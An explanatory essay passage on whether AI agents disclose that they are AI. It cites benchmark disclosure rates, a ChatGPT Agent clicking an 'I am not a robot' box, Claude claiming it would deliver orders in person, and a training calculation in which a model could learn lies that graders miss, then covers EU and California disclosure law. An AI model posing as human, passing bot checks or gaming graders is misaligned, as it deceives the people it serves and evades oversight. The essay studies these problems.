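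*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests a case between instructed and spontaneous lying. It gave models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but didn't tell them whether to admit being an AI. It then asked them questions that real people had written. When the question was direct, disclosure rates across 17 text models ranged from 8% to 92%. The benchmark counts evasive replies as failures to disclose, so the remaining answers weren't all lies.

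The wording of the question affected how often models disclosed that they were AI more than the choice of model did. Even the six models that did best, three in text and three in speech, disclosed it only 3–27% of the time when given the single added instruction "Never say you are AI."

Cases of an agent posing as a person without being told to are harder to find. Futurism reported that in 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent clicking an "I am not a robot" button during a routine job on what seemed to be a link-conversion site. Nobody appears to have told the agent to pose as a person, but it deceived a website rather than a person, and the user could watch it happen.

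In an experiment that Anthropic described the same year, Claude ran a small office shop and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its instructions had described it as a digital agent. The claim gained the shop nothing and the customers knew they were dealing with an AI, so it looks more like confusion than strategy. The access gap can't explain that kind of mistake.

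Nearly all the clear cases of a model denying to a person that it is an AI come from tests in which someone had given it a task or role that called for the denial. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents in ordinary use falsely claim to be human to finish a job. The companies that run these agents could check their records for such claims.

### Training instead of deterrence

Unlike the offender in Becker's model, an AI agent has no savings to lose and can't be imprisoned. Shutting down one copy for lying has about as much effect as closing one free email account, because the operator can start another copy.

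Copying also helps defenders. If a company changes how it trains a model, the change reaches every copy of the new version, whereas police can't change how all human scammers behave. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o said it was an AI in response to 13% of direct questions, and its later GPT-5.1 did so for 86%. The two models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training, but they suggest that a company can raise a low rate. However, these changes don't reach models that people have already downloaded, and a fraudster can choose one of those.

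Training has a break-even condition of its own. Suppose a company gives a model one point in training for each completed task. As in the shop example, the model completes 95% of tasks by posing as a person and 20% by declaring itself. If graders catch a share q of the lies and deduct P points for each one they catch, honesty earns more on average only when

0.95 − qP < 0.20

which means that qP must exceed 0.75. If the graders catch one lie in ten, the penalty has to be more than 7.5 points. If shops let declared agents complete 90% of tasks, half a point is enough. Better access for declared agents would therefore also make it easier to train honest ones. Real training is less tidy than this, and a model might learn to tell only the lies that graders miss.

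*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies train models to identify themselves as AI whenever someone asks directly. The paper separates what a system is from the role it plays, so a companion chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" as part of a role but should never say yes to "Are you a human?" An operator can remove a website's AI label by building a different website, but trained behavior stays with the model. That behavior is still weak, since hostile instructions could suppress disclosure almost entirely in the paper's tests.

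The operators who write such instructions do respond to punishment, and so do the companies that supply the models. Those companies are much easier to find than a scammer.

### Duties to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

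The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents in detail. Under them, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If its maker can't predict whether it will deal with people, it should identify itself wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. It should also say what it is when asked. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

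A dot that emails a shop assistant about a refund would fall under these rules. The duty would rest on OpenAI, since the Act doesn't cover people who use AI for personal purposes. An agent that ticks a box on a web page is probably outside the rules if only software reads the result, because Article 50 protects people, not websites. The law mostly leaves it to sites to stop agents from passing automated checks. A Web Bot Auth signature wouldn't satisfy the duty, because the guidelines don't accept a machine-readable mark that the person can't see.

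A narrower California law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

A duty to answer honestly would not be enough, because many people never ask. When *RealityTest* put people in ambiguous situations and told them to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of their responses asked directly. The European rule requires notice no later than the first interaction. *RealityTest* collected its questions in April 2026, before the rule applied, so its results don't show whether companies now comply.

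Disclosure can also widen the access gap. Suppose a company's agents make ten million calls a year to book restaurant tables, and each booking is worth €2 to the company. If 95% of calls succeed when the agent sounds human but restaurants hang up on half of the declared agents, keeping quiet is worth €9 million a year. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the largest fine would be €30 million, so it would remove the incentive only if the chance of paying it exceeded 30% a year. If restaurants took 90% of the declared calls, keeping quiet would be worth €1 million, and a chance of about 3% would be enough. (All the figures except the limit on the fine are invented.)
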